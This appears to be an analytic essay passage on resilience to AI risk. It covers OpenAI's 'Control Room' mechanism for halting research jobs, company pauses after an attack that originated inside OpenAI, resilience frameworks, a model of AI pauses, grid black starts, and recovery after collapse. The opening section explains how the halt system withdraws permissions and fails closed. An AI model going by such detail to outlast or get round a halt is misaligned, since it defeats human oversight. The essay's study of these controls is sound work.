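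OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains that every job needs permission each time it requests output from a model, and that Control Room can withdraw this permission. An old permission can remain in temporary storage for up to 35 seconds, which sets the 35-second limit. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until service returns.

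These delays matter more when a problem grows faster. The table shows how fast a problem would have to grow to become about 2.7 times larger during each delay. That increase is the limit for a response that depends only on the problem's current size.

| Delay | Length | Too slow if the problem doubles within |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room carries out a halt | 35 seconds | 24 seconds |
| OpenAI ends the September run | 2.5 hours | 1.7 hours |
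| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours | 2.1 days |
| California's usual deadline | 15 days | 10.4 days |

Control Room shortens only the last step. In September, the run ended more than two hours after the reviewers arrived, and a faster switch would not have helped them decide. The legal deadlines cover only the first step, after which a regulator still has to read the report and act on it.

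The system works as a circuit breaker partly because a research job can stop without hurting anyone. It does not cover ChatGPT or other public services, for which OpenAI says it has separate emergency procedures.

A circuit breaker at one company cannot stop the others. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. By late September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a moderate slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly supported him. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman had discussed a voluntary joint pause at a staff meeting, but that rivals might find it hard to agree on one.

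Short pauses also do little by themselves to slow the growth of AI abilities. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If a model's abilities doubled every six months, stopping completely for 25 days would leave them about 9 per cent lower than otherwise, and they would then grow as fast as before. OpenAI's pauses were only partial, and it had released Astra by 11 September. The pauses were useful mainly because they gave staff time to improve the safeguards.

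### Helping society absorb shocks

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue that restrictions on AI models will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers can build powerful systems without safeguards. They therefore look for places to interrupt the chain of causes between the use of an AI system and the harm it does. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it so that it does no initial damage, or remedy the damage afterwards.

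Suppose criminals use AI for 1,000 attacks on companies a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. Halving the number of attacks, their success rate and the cost of each success would reduce the total to $12.5 million. If a new unrestricted model then increased the number of attacks tenfold, the total would rise to $125 million. Without the defences that halved the success rate and the remedies that halved the cost of each success, it would rise to $500 million.

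*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts indicators of how well prepared a country is into three groups. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose the country to harm. Coping capacity covers what helps it respond right after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers what reduces the risk over a longer period.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
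|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health and density; access to dangerous materials |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security specialists; adoption of software patches | Emergency plans; trained medics; stockpiles of treatments |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; AI literacy | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning |

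Some of these indicators could mislead. Gandhi and colleagues suggest using the number of GitHub users as a rough guide to the number of security specialists, but anyone can open an account. They also count widespread patching as a strength. It usually is, but rushed patches may have contributed to the bank outages of November 2026. A better indicator might combine how quickly organisations install patches with how often those patches break something.

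Nobody seems to have checked the framework against outcomes. Gandhi and colleagues call their choice of indicators "indicative only". When they tried the framework on Australia, they found areas to improve, such as medical stockpiles and the screening of purchases, but did not attempt an overall score. They could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no defined ideal or scores for other countries to compare it with.

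One of their data sources, the Global Health Security Index, shows why such checks matter. In 2019 it ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness, shortly before Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans. Researchers later found that the index predicted deaths better after they adjusted for countries' age structures and unreported deaths. A simple comparison with outcomes can therefore understate an index's accuracy, but nobody can judge that accuracy without some comparison.

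*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents. A company adds to vulnerability when its agents spread widely or enter critical infrastructure. It adds to coping capacity when it gives customers tools to detect failures and helps them recover. Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), limits on use in critical settings and open reporting of failures add to adaptive capacity. Simons and colleagues also point out that friction between people with different experience helps a group catch mistakes that a swarm of similar agents might carry through to the end.

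Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's public documents. These can show what the company promises, but only a record of failures could show whether those promises help customers recover faster. They also acknowledge an objection to the whole approach, which is that talk of resilience can make AI's spread seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust. They add that each organisation tends to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread so widely.

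### AI in power and water systems

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, December 2026) applies this concern to critical infrastructure in the United States. AI is becoming essential to running the power grid, and data centres need electricity, water and communications, so AI and infrastructure depend on each other, like the networks in Buldyrev's model. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in during a failure or reverse the change.

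Pendleton and colleagues compare the adoption of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The Carnegie agenda applies practices from earlier technologies to AI and calls for action now, before the systems become too costly to change. It proposes remedies but no scored indicators. The practices' success with older technology is a reason to try them on AI, but they need testing again because AI also fails in ways that older technology did not.

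*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that AI systems can handle uncertainty that resembles their training data but struggle with cascading failures that go beyond it. The paper therefore recommends bounded autonomy, in which an AI system acts alone only within set limits. This works only if the people who take over beyond those limits have kept enough skill to do so.

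Somebody also has to know which systems depend on which. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* points out that the United States does not formally recognise the AI sector as critical infrastructure, so the sector lacks the arrangements that recognised sectors have for sharing information and mapping their assets. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* warns of an "institutional mirage", in which safeguards look sound on paper but rely on staff, infrastructure and chains of command that often fail first in a crisis.

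### A model of pausing AI

In 2026, researchers built a system dynamics model to explore what would lead governments to limit AI's capabilities. In the model, capability is a stock that drives its own growth, because better AI speeds up research and attracts investment. Safety research also benefits from better AI, but it competes with capability work. Present harms and fears about the future add to public grievance, which leads to regulation that slows capability growth. Companies that profit from AI spend some of their profits lobbying against regulation, which weakens this balancing loop.

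The model's numbers come largely from judgement. It puts everything on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats scandals as a smooth rate of incidents, although real ones come as sudden shocks. When a result seemed implausible, the model's builders reconsidered the logic behind it. That is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it means that a plausible result is not independent evidence. They have not yet tested systematically how much the results change with the inputs.

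Their clearest result comes from a much smaller model, in which the gap between a growing capacity and its limits causes people to add more limits. A pair of equations with the same behaviour is

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L),

where C is capability, L is the strength of the limits, a is how fast capability grows and b is how strongly people respond to the gap. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap grows at the rate a − b. Suppose that C starts at 1 and L at 0, and that a is 0.5 per year. Without any limits, capability would reach 148 after ten years.

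| b | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 32.9 | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 | Growth in a straight line |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 | Levels off at 6 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |

The threshold at b = a follows from the form of the equations and holds for any value of a, but the levels and dates depend on the chosen numbers. The equations also assume that limits take effect at once and never weaken. If lobbying removes 5 per cent of the limits each year, capability never levels off, even with b at 1, and eventually doubles about every 16 years. If limits only take effect after two years, no value of b can stop the growth, because unchecked capability grows 2.7-fold in that time. A lasting pause would therefore require deciding on limits quickly and renewing them constantly.

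In the full model, concern also has to pass through many steps before it becomes a rule, and some is lost at each. If each of five steps passes on 70 per cent, only 17 per cent gets through. A mild transparency law could therefore matter a great deal if it removed a step or shortened a delay. Public overreaction to an incident could also make up for earlier losses, but at the risk of overcorrection.

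### Where should the effort go?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the pace, there is still time to build resilience. It also works against dangers from any company or country, including those that ignore a pause.

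People who want slower development can reply that the July attack started inside OpenAI and did not depend on customers adopting anything, so the slow pace of organisations did not protect Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. An attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked, so hacking is among the tasks that AI does better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries, and several leading safety experts made a similar appeal in a public letter after the attack. Slower development would also give institutions more time to carry out the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want.

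Others expect AI itself to strengthen defence. OpenAI thinks models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, includes AI-enabled defence of industrial equipment among its 18 recommendations. Attackers already use AI against such equipment, so a pause that also held back defensive tools could leave old flaws open for longer. The best reply is that defenders must also test fixes, and in November 2026 organisations had more fixes than they could comfortably test. Defenders that use similar models may also all miss the same flaw.

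The choice of measure depends partly on how quickly the danger arrives. A utility can't train new engineers in the months between model releases, so against sudden new hacking abilities it has to rely on slower releases or automated defence. Neither would restore workers' bargaining power if they lost it over twenty years. That would take institutional reform, which might well come in time if it started now.

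### Failures that no measure yet corrects

The measures already in use deal mainly with sudden events at AI companies. None of them preserves the influence people have because employers and governments need them. The automation tax would slow the loss of that influence, but it remains a proposal.

The erosion of knowledge gets even less attention. Gandhi and colleagues include AI literacy and the supply of future security specialists among their indicators, but measuring these does not create training places. Neither the incident laws nor OpenAI's safeguards give people a reason to keep investigating things for themselves and publishing what they find.

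These measures also largely fail to cover shrinking safety margins outside AI companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers, but the margin may shrink elsewhere, such as when a utility loses its last shift of workers who can run the plant by hand. The Carnegie agenda describes this danger but only offers advice. None of the measures provides a warning that a society is approaching a threshold.

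These losses have no obvious starting date and no single company to blame, so they are hard to cover in a law about incidents. When employers in the earlier example halved their intake of trainee grid engineers, there would have been no incident to report.

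## How damaged systems recover

When employers in that example went back to their old intake, the workforce took another 45 years to recover fully. Removing a cause may not restore what it damaged, either because the system refills slowly, as it did here, or because it has settled into a different stable state. In the second case, waiting longer does not help.

### Bringing back a bare pasture

The overgrazed pasture has this second problem. If the grazing pressure is 2.5, the farmer can restore the pasture by cutting the pressure below 1.79 and waiting. The farmer can also keep the herd and sow grass, but this works only if the vegetation gets past the boundary at 3.69 units, eight times what grows there now. Doing some of each is easier, because reducing the pressure to 2 lowers the boundary to 2 units.

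The relief can also be temporary, as long as it lasts long enough. If the farmer takes every animal away, the grass passes 3.69 units after about 2.5 units of time, and then the whole herd can return. If the herd comes back after 2 units of time, when there are only 2.6 units of grass, the pasture goes bare again. A recovery programme that stops slightly too early can therefore have no lasting effect, even if the system was improving when it stopped.

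A farmer who can do none of this may have to use the land differently. Liu and colleagues treat the capacity to adapt or transform after an extreme shock as a separate kind of resilience. The Maya who left their cities and carried on elsewhere recovered in this sense. But almost any group of survivors has adapted somehow, so a claim of recovery is more useful if it specifies which functions came back and for whom.

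### Restarting a network from one point

In some systems, removing the pressure never works by itself. Suppose x is the average activity in a network, such as firms that buy from each other, and K is the combined strength of each member's links. A simple model is

dx/dt = −x + K·x²/(1 + x²).

Each node's activity, x, fades by itself, and active neighbours renew it. If the strength of the links, K, is above 2, the network has an active state. But the inactive state, x = 0, is stable for every K, because idle neighbours pass on almost nothing. Repairing the links of an inactive network therefore does not restart it. The network still needs a push, but repairs lower the level that activity must exceed for the network to recover, from 0.5 at K = 2.5 to 0.1 at K = 10.

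In 2022, network researchers used equations of this kind to work out when activating a single node can revive a whole network. They first repair the network, then hold one node active until its neighbours become active, and their neighbours in turn. In a model of gene regulation where each neighbour led on to about three others, this failed however high they held the node's activity. With about ten others, it worked if they held the activity above 1 (it failed at 0.9 and succeeded at 1.1). Raising the node's activity further can't make up for missing links, because its effect on its neighbours levels off.

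One active node can restart a whole system only if the links are dense and strong enough to pass activity on, and if most of them help rather than hinder. In a simulation of gut bacteria, about three-quarters of the links were competitive. One species, *Pseudomonas putida*, could in principle have revived 359 others through its links, but it failed to restart the community until researchers supplied three nutrients that the bacteria had been competing for. In a simulated brain, strong links between the two halves let the working half restart the other.

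A network can also restart by chance, as researchers showed in 2014 with a model in which nodes fail and recover at random and failures spread to neighbours. Suppose each firm trades with ten others. At any time a fifth of firms are shut because of their own problems, and of the remaining firms that have six or more partners shut, four-fifths shut too. The network can then settle with either about 20 or about 83 per cent of firms shut, and the boundary between the two outcomes is at about 59 per cent. In a mostly shut network of 20 firms, about five extra firms have to reopen at once to cross that boundary, which will happen sooner or later. With 1,000 firms it takes about 240, which practically never happens by chance, so a large economy would need somebody to coordinate the reopening.

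Nobody has shown that whole economies follow these equations, but power engineers face a similar problem whenever a grid goes dead.

### Restarting the grid in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, rising voltage made generators in Spain disconnect one after another, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. The immediate cause, the high voltage, disappeared within seconds as the supply failed. The grid stayed down because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any.

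A black start begins at a power station that can start without electricity from the grid, often a hydroelectric plant with a battery or a small diesel generator to open its gates. Engineers use its output to start a larger station. They then connect customers in small blocks, because supply and demand must match at every moment and too large a block can stall the generators. This creates an electrical island, which they join to other islands once the frequencies match.

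By 3:30 p.m. eight such islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. But Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the official investigation, reports that attempts failed in at least six areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, and that operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. France and Morocco still had power and supplied some across their borders. Portugal's operator had restored its whole grid by 12:22 a.m. Spain's operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 7 a.m., about eighteen and a half hours after the collapse.

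Some equipment that should have worked without the grid did not. Some black-start units were hard to start. Voice communications failed at power stations and local distribution companies, though the national operators' systems kept working. Rooftop solar panels also made islands unstable. If an operator connects a district that needs 10 megawatts, and its panels start supplying 15 a few minutes later, the district sends 5 megawatts into the island that nobody controls.

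The investigators recommend realistic black-start tests and joint exercises at least every three years. They also want grid operators and key power stations to have 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks. Those communications would have outlasted the 2025 blackout by about five and a half hours, which is a fairly small margin if the next blackout damages equipment or happens when neighbouring countries have no power to spare. The recommendations are voluntary, and operators can easily save money by cutting a generator that may sit idle for twenty years.

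### Bombed cities

Cities can regain their populations even after enormous physical destruction. In 1945 American bombers burned about half the built-up area of a typical target city in Japan. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), by the economists Davis and Weinstein, compared 303 Japanese cities, most of which the bombing had hardly touched. For every 10 per cent of its population that a city lost to bombing, relative to the others, it gained about 10 per cent on them between 1947 and 1960. After allowing for growth before the war, Davis and Weinstein estimated that bombed cities had made up about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965, though the margin of error for 1965 runs from about 70 to 135 per cent of the loss.

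Most of the lost population had fled rather than died, so much of the recovery consisted of people going home. That can't fully explain why Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth trends, because the bombs immediately killed at least a fifth of Hiroshima's population and at least 8 per cent of Nagasaki's. Reconstruction subsidies made little difference, accounting for less than one percentage point of the 55 to 96 per cent growth in the four worst-hit cities.

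Davis and Weinstein later examined 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, and found no sign that bombing had moved cities to a different stable state. Even the same industries typically came back. If people are drawn to a city by its harbour or river, the city has only one stable state and no threshold to cross. Hiroshima's ruined centre regained its pre-war pattern within five years. Other research suggests this was partly because people expected others to return, which made returning worthwhile for them too.

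These studies compare cities within one country, so they can't show how Japan as a whole recovered. They also can't measure the effect of anything that helped every city equally, including the national government, the schools, the railways and American aid. Millions of soldiers and civilians also came home from overseas. So the small effect of subsidies doesn't mean outside help was unimportant.

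Germany provides a partial test. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, which found that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's had, but those in East Germany did not follow this pattern. Both halves had lost the same war and had similar cities. Afterwards the East had central planning, Soviet removal of factories and steady emigration to the West, so institutions and treatment by outside powers probably mattered more than the bombs. Because these changes happened together, the comparison can't show which mattered most.

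Places that recovered quickly could draw on others that were still intact, as Spain could on France and Hiroshima on the rest of Japan. In southern Mesopotamia, by contrast, the number of settlements kept falling for about a thousand years after the Third Dynasty of Ur collapsed.

### Could people rebuild after a global collapse?

After a global collapse, no functioning society would be left to help the others. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (Rodriguez, 2020) defines such a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport, communications and government systems for more than six months, and considers three catastrophes that might cause one.

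| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects the remaining shops and food stocks to last the smaller surviving population between one and ten years, a "grace period" in which people could learn to farm. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. But general competence is a poor substitute for local knowledge. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, despite their training and supplies, in places where the Inuit lived well.

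Her strongest argument is that a single surviving group could be enough to repopulate the Earth, which she estimates would take at least 100 to 1,000 people. If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, that chance would be 45 per cent, but she finds it hard to believe that groups so large would each have a 99 per cent chance of dying out.

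Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation treats the groups' fates as independent. If one cause, such as a new disease, had a 5 per cent chance of killing them all, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Rodriguez leaves aside whether survivors would rebuild an industrial society, and people could survive for thousands of years without doing so. One worry is fuel, because early industry used coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and much of it is gone. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover, but argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for leaving accessible coal in the ground as insurance. Survivors would have some advantages over the first industrialists, including refined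 metal in every ruined city and the knowledge that vaccines and electric motors are possible. Wood and rivers could also provide energy. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, but it has intact roads and machine shops, so its example is weak evidence of how fast a ruined country could expand production.

Written knowledge would help only people who could use it. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) discusses "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge for rebuilding. It points out that knowing what a bicycle is differs from knowing how to ride one, and that survivors may not find the kits or understand them. The seed vault on Svalbard stores over a million samples, but survivors would still need to know when to plant them.

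### Ten simulated futures

Blanco and colleagues also simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In each, society starts with a stock of resources R₀ and uses up δ of it every year. Society collapses when the stock runs out or when a disaster strikes, which has a fixed chance of happening each year. It then lies dormant for a set number of years and restarts with a set fraction of R₀. They ran each scenario 200 times with slightly varied numbers and measured how much of the time society was active.

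Five scenarios have no random disasters, so readers can estimate their results by hand. In the Ouroboros scenario, R₀ is 800 and δ is 1.3, so the first collapse comes after 615 years. Society lies dormant for 70 years, restarts with 35 per cent of its original stock and lasts another 215 years. After another 70 dormant years, it is active for the last 29, which makes 860 active years out of 1,000.

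| Scenario | Years until first collapse | Time active, by pencil | Time active, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | Never | 100% | 100% |
| Out of Eden | Never | 100% | 100% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 | 93% | 91% |
| Ouroboros | 615 | 86% | 87% |
| Living with the Land | 240 | 38% | 38% |

Golden Age and Out of Eden can't collapse because Blanco and colleagues set both their resource use and their chance of disaster to zero. Living with the Land is described as a low-impact society, but it does worst of the ten scenarios because it has the highest rate of resource use. Blanco and colleagues say their values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation", so the simulations can't show that one form of government lasts longer than another.

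Their sensitivity tests are more useful. In most of the scenarios that collapse, the results depend most on the rate of resource use and on the fraction of resources that society has when it restarts. But this also follows from the model's design, in which only a collapse replenishes resources. The share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect, because technology in the model influences neither resource use nor the length of the dormant period. The model therefore can't help predict what happens when people have left their knowledge to machines.

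### What reliance on AI changes

Reliance on AI could make a black start (restarting a grid after a total blackout) harder without anyone noticing beforehand. If software normally balances the grid, engineers may rarely do it by hand. The software may then be unavailable when they need it, because data centres need a steady supply of electricity, which a restarting grid can't provide. A utility can guard against both problems by running its restoration software on its own machines with their own generator, and by making engineers practise without it. An engineer who took part in one exercise every three years would complete about 13 in a forty-year career.

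AI also has an advantage in recovery because people can copy it. Each new grid engineer takes five years to train, but one surviving copy of a model could serve every region with suitable computers. Unlike a manual, it could also answer questions, so it might help survivors turn written knowledge into practical skill.

Survivors would have a limited time to use AI before the computers running it failed. Suppose a region has 1,000 working AI chips, can't make more, and loses 10 per cent of those left each year. It would have 590 after five years, when the first new engineers qualified, and about 120 after twenty. That could be ample time if people used the AI to learn. If they used it only to get answers, they would be as dependent on it after twenty years as at the start, with far fewer chips. Survivors could also lose the use of every copy of the AI at once if all the copies needed a licence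 check from a company that no longer existed.

Lost human influence would in one respect be harder to restore than electricity. After a blackout, everyone wants the lights back on and can tell when they are. If AI systems ran an economy well while citizens lost their say, many people might see nothing to repair, and those who benefited would control the means of repair.

The methods that revive a pasture have rough equivalents in a society that runs on AI. A government could reduce the pressure by limiting automation, but if employers had already reorganised around AI, a small cut might not restore workers' bargaining power. It could give citizens back some power directly, through shares in AI companies that no later government could easily take away. Or people could settle into a new arrangement in which their rights no longer depended on anyone needing their work. Each of these requires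 somebody with enough power to carry it out, and that power has already declined.

People have regained lost influence without a collapse before. In 1980 Polish strikers won the right to an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government suppressed it the following year, but by 1989 needed its cooperation enough to negotiate with it and hold partly free elections, which Solidarity won. This precedent may not apply to a government with machines capable enough to replace workers, because Poland's government needed workers to run its shipyards and mines.

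Countries where people had kept their influence might help from outside, as France helped Spain, through trade terms or by taking in those who left. Inside a country, institutions that people can still run without AI, such as elections with paper ballots and courts whose judges can decide a case unaided, could help restart the others, much as a black-start unit helps restart a power grid. People would have to practise running them without AI regularly, even when AI could do the work faster.
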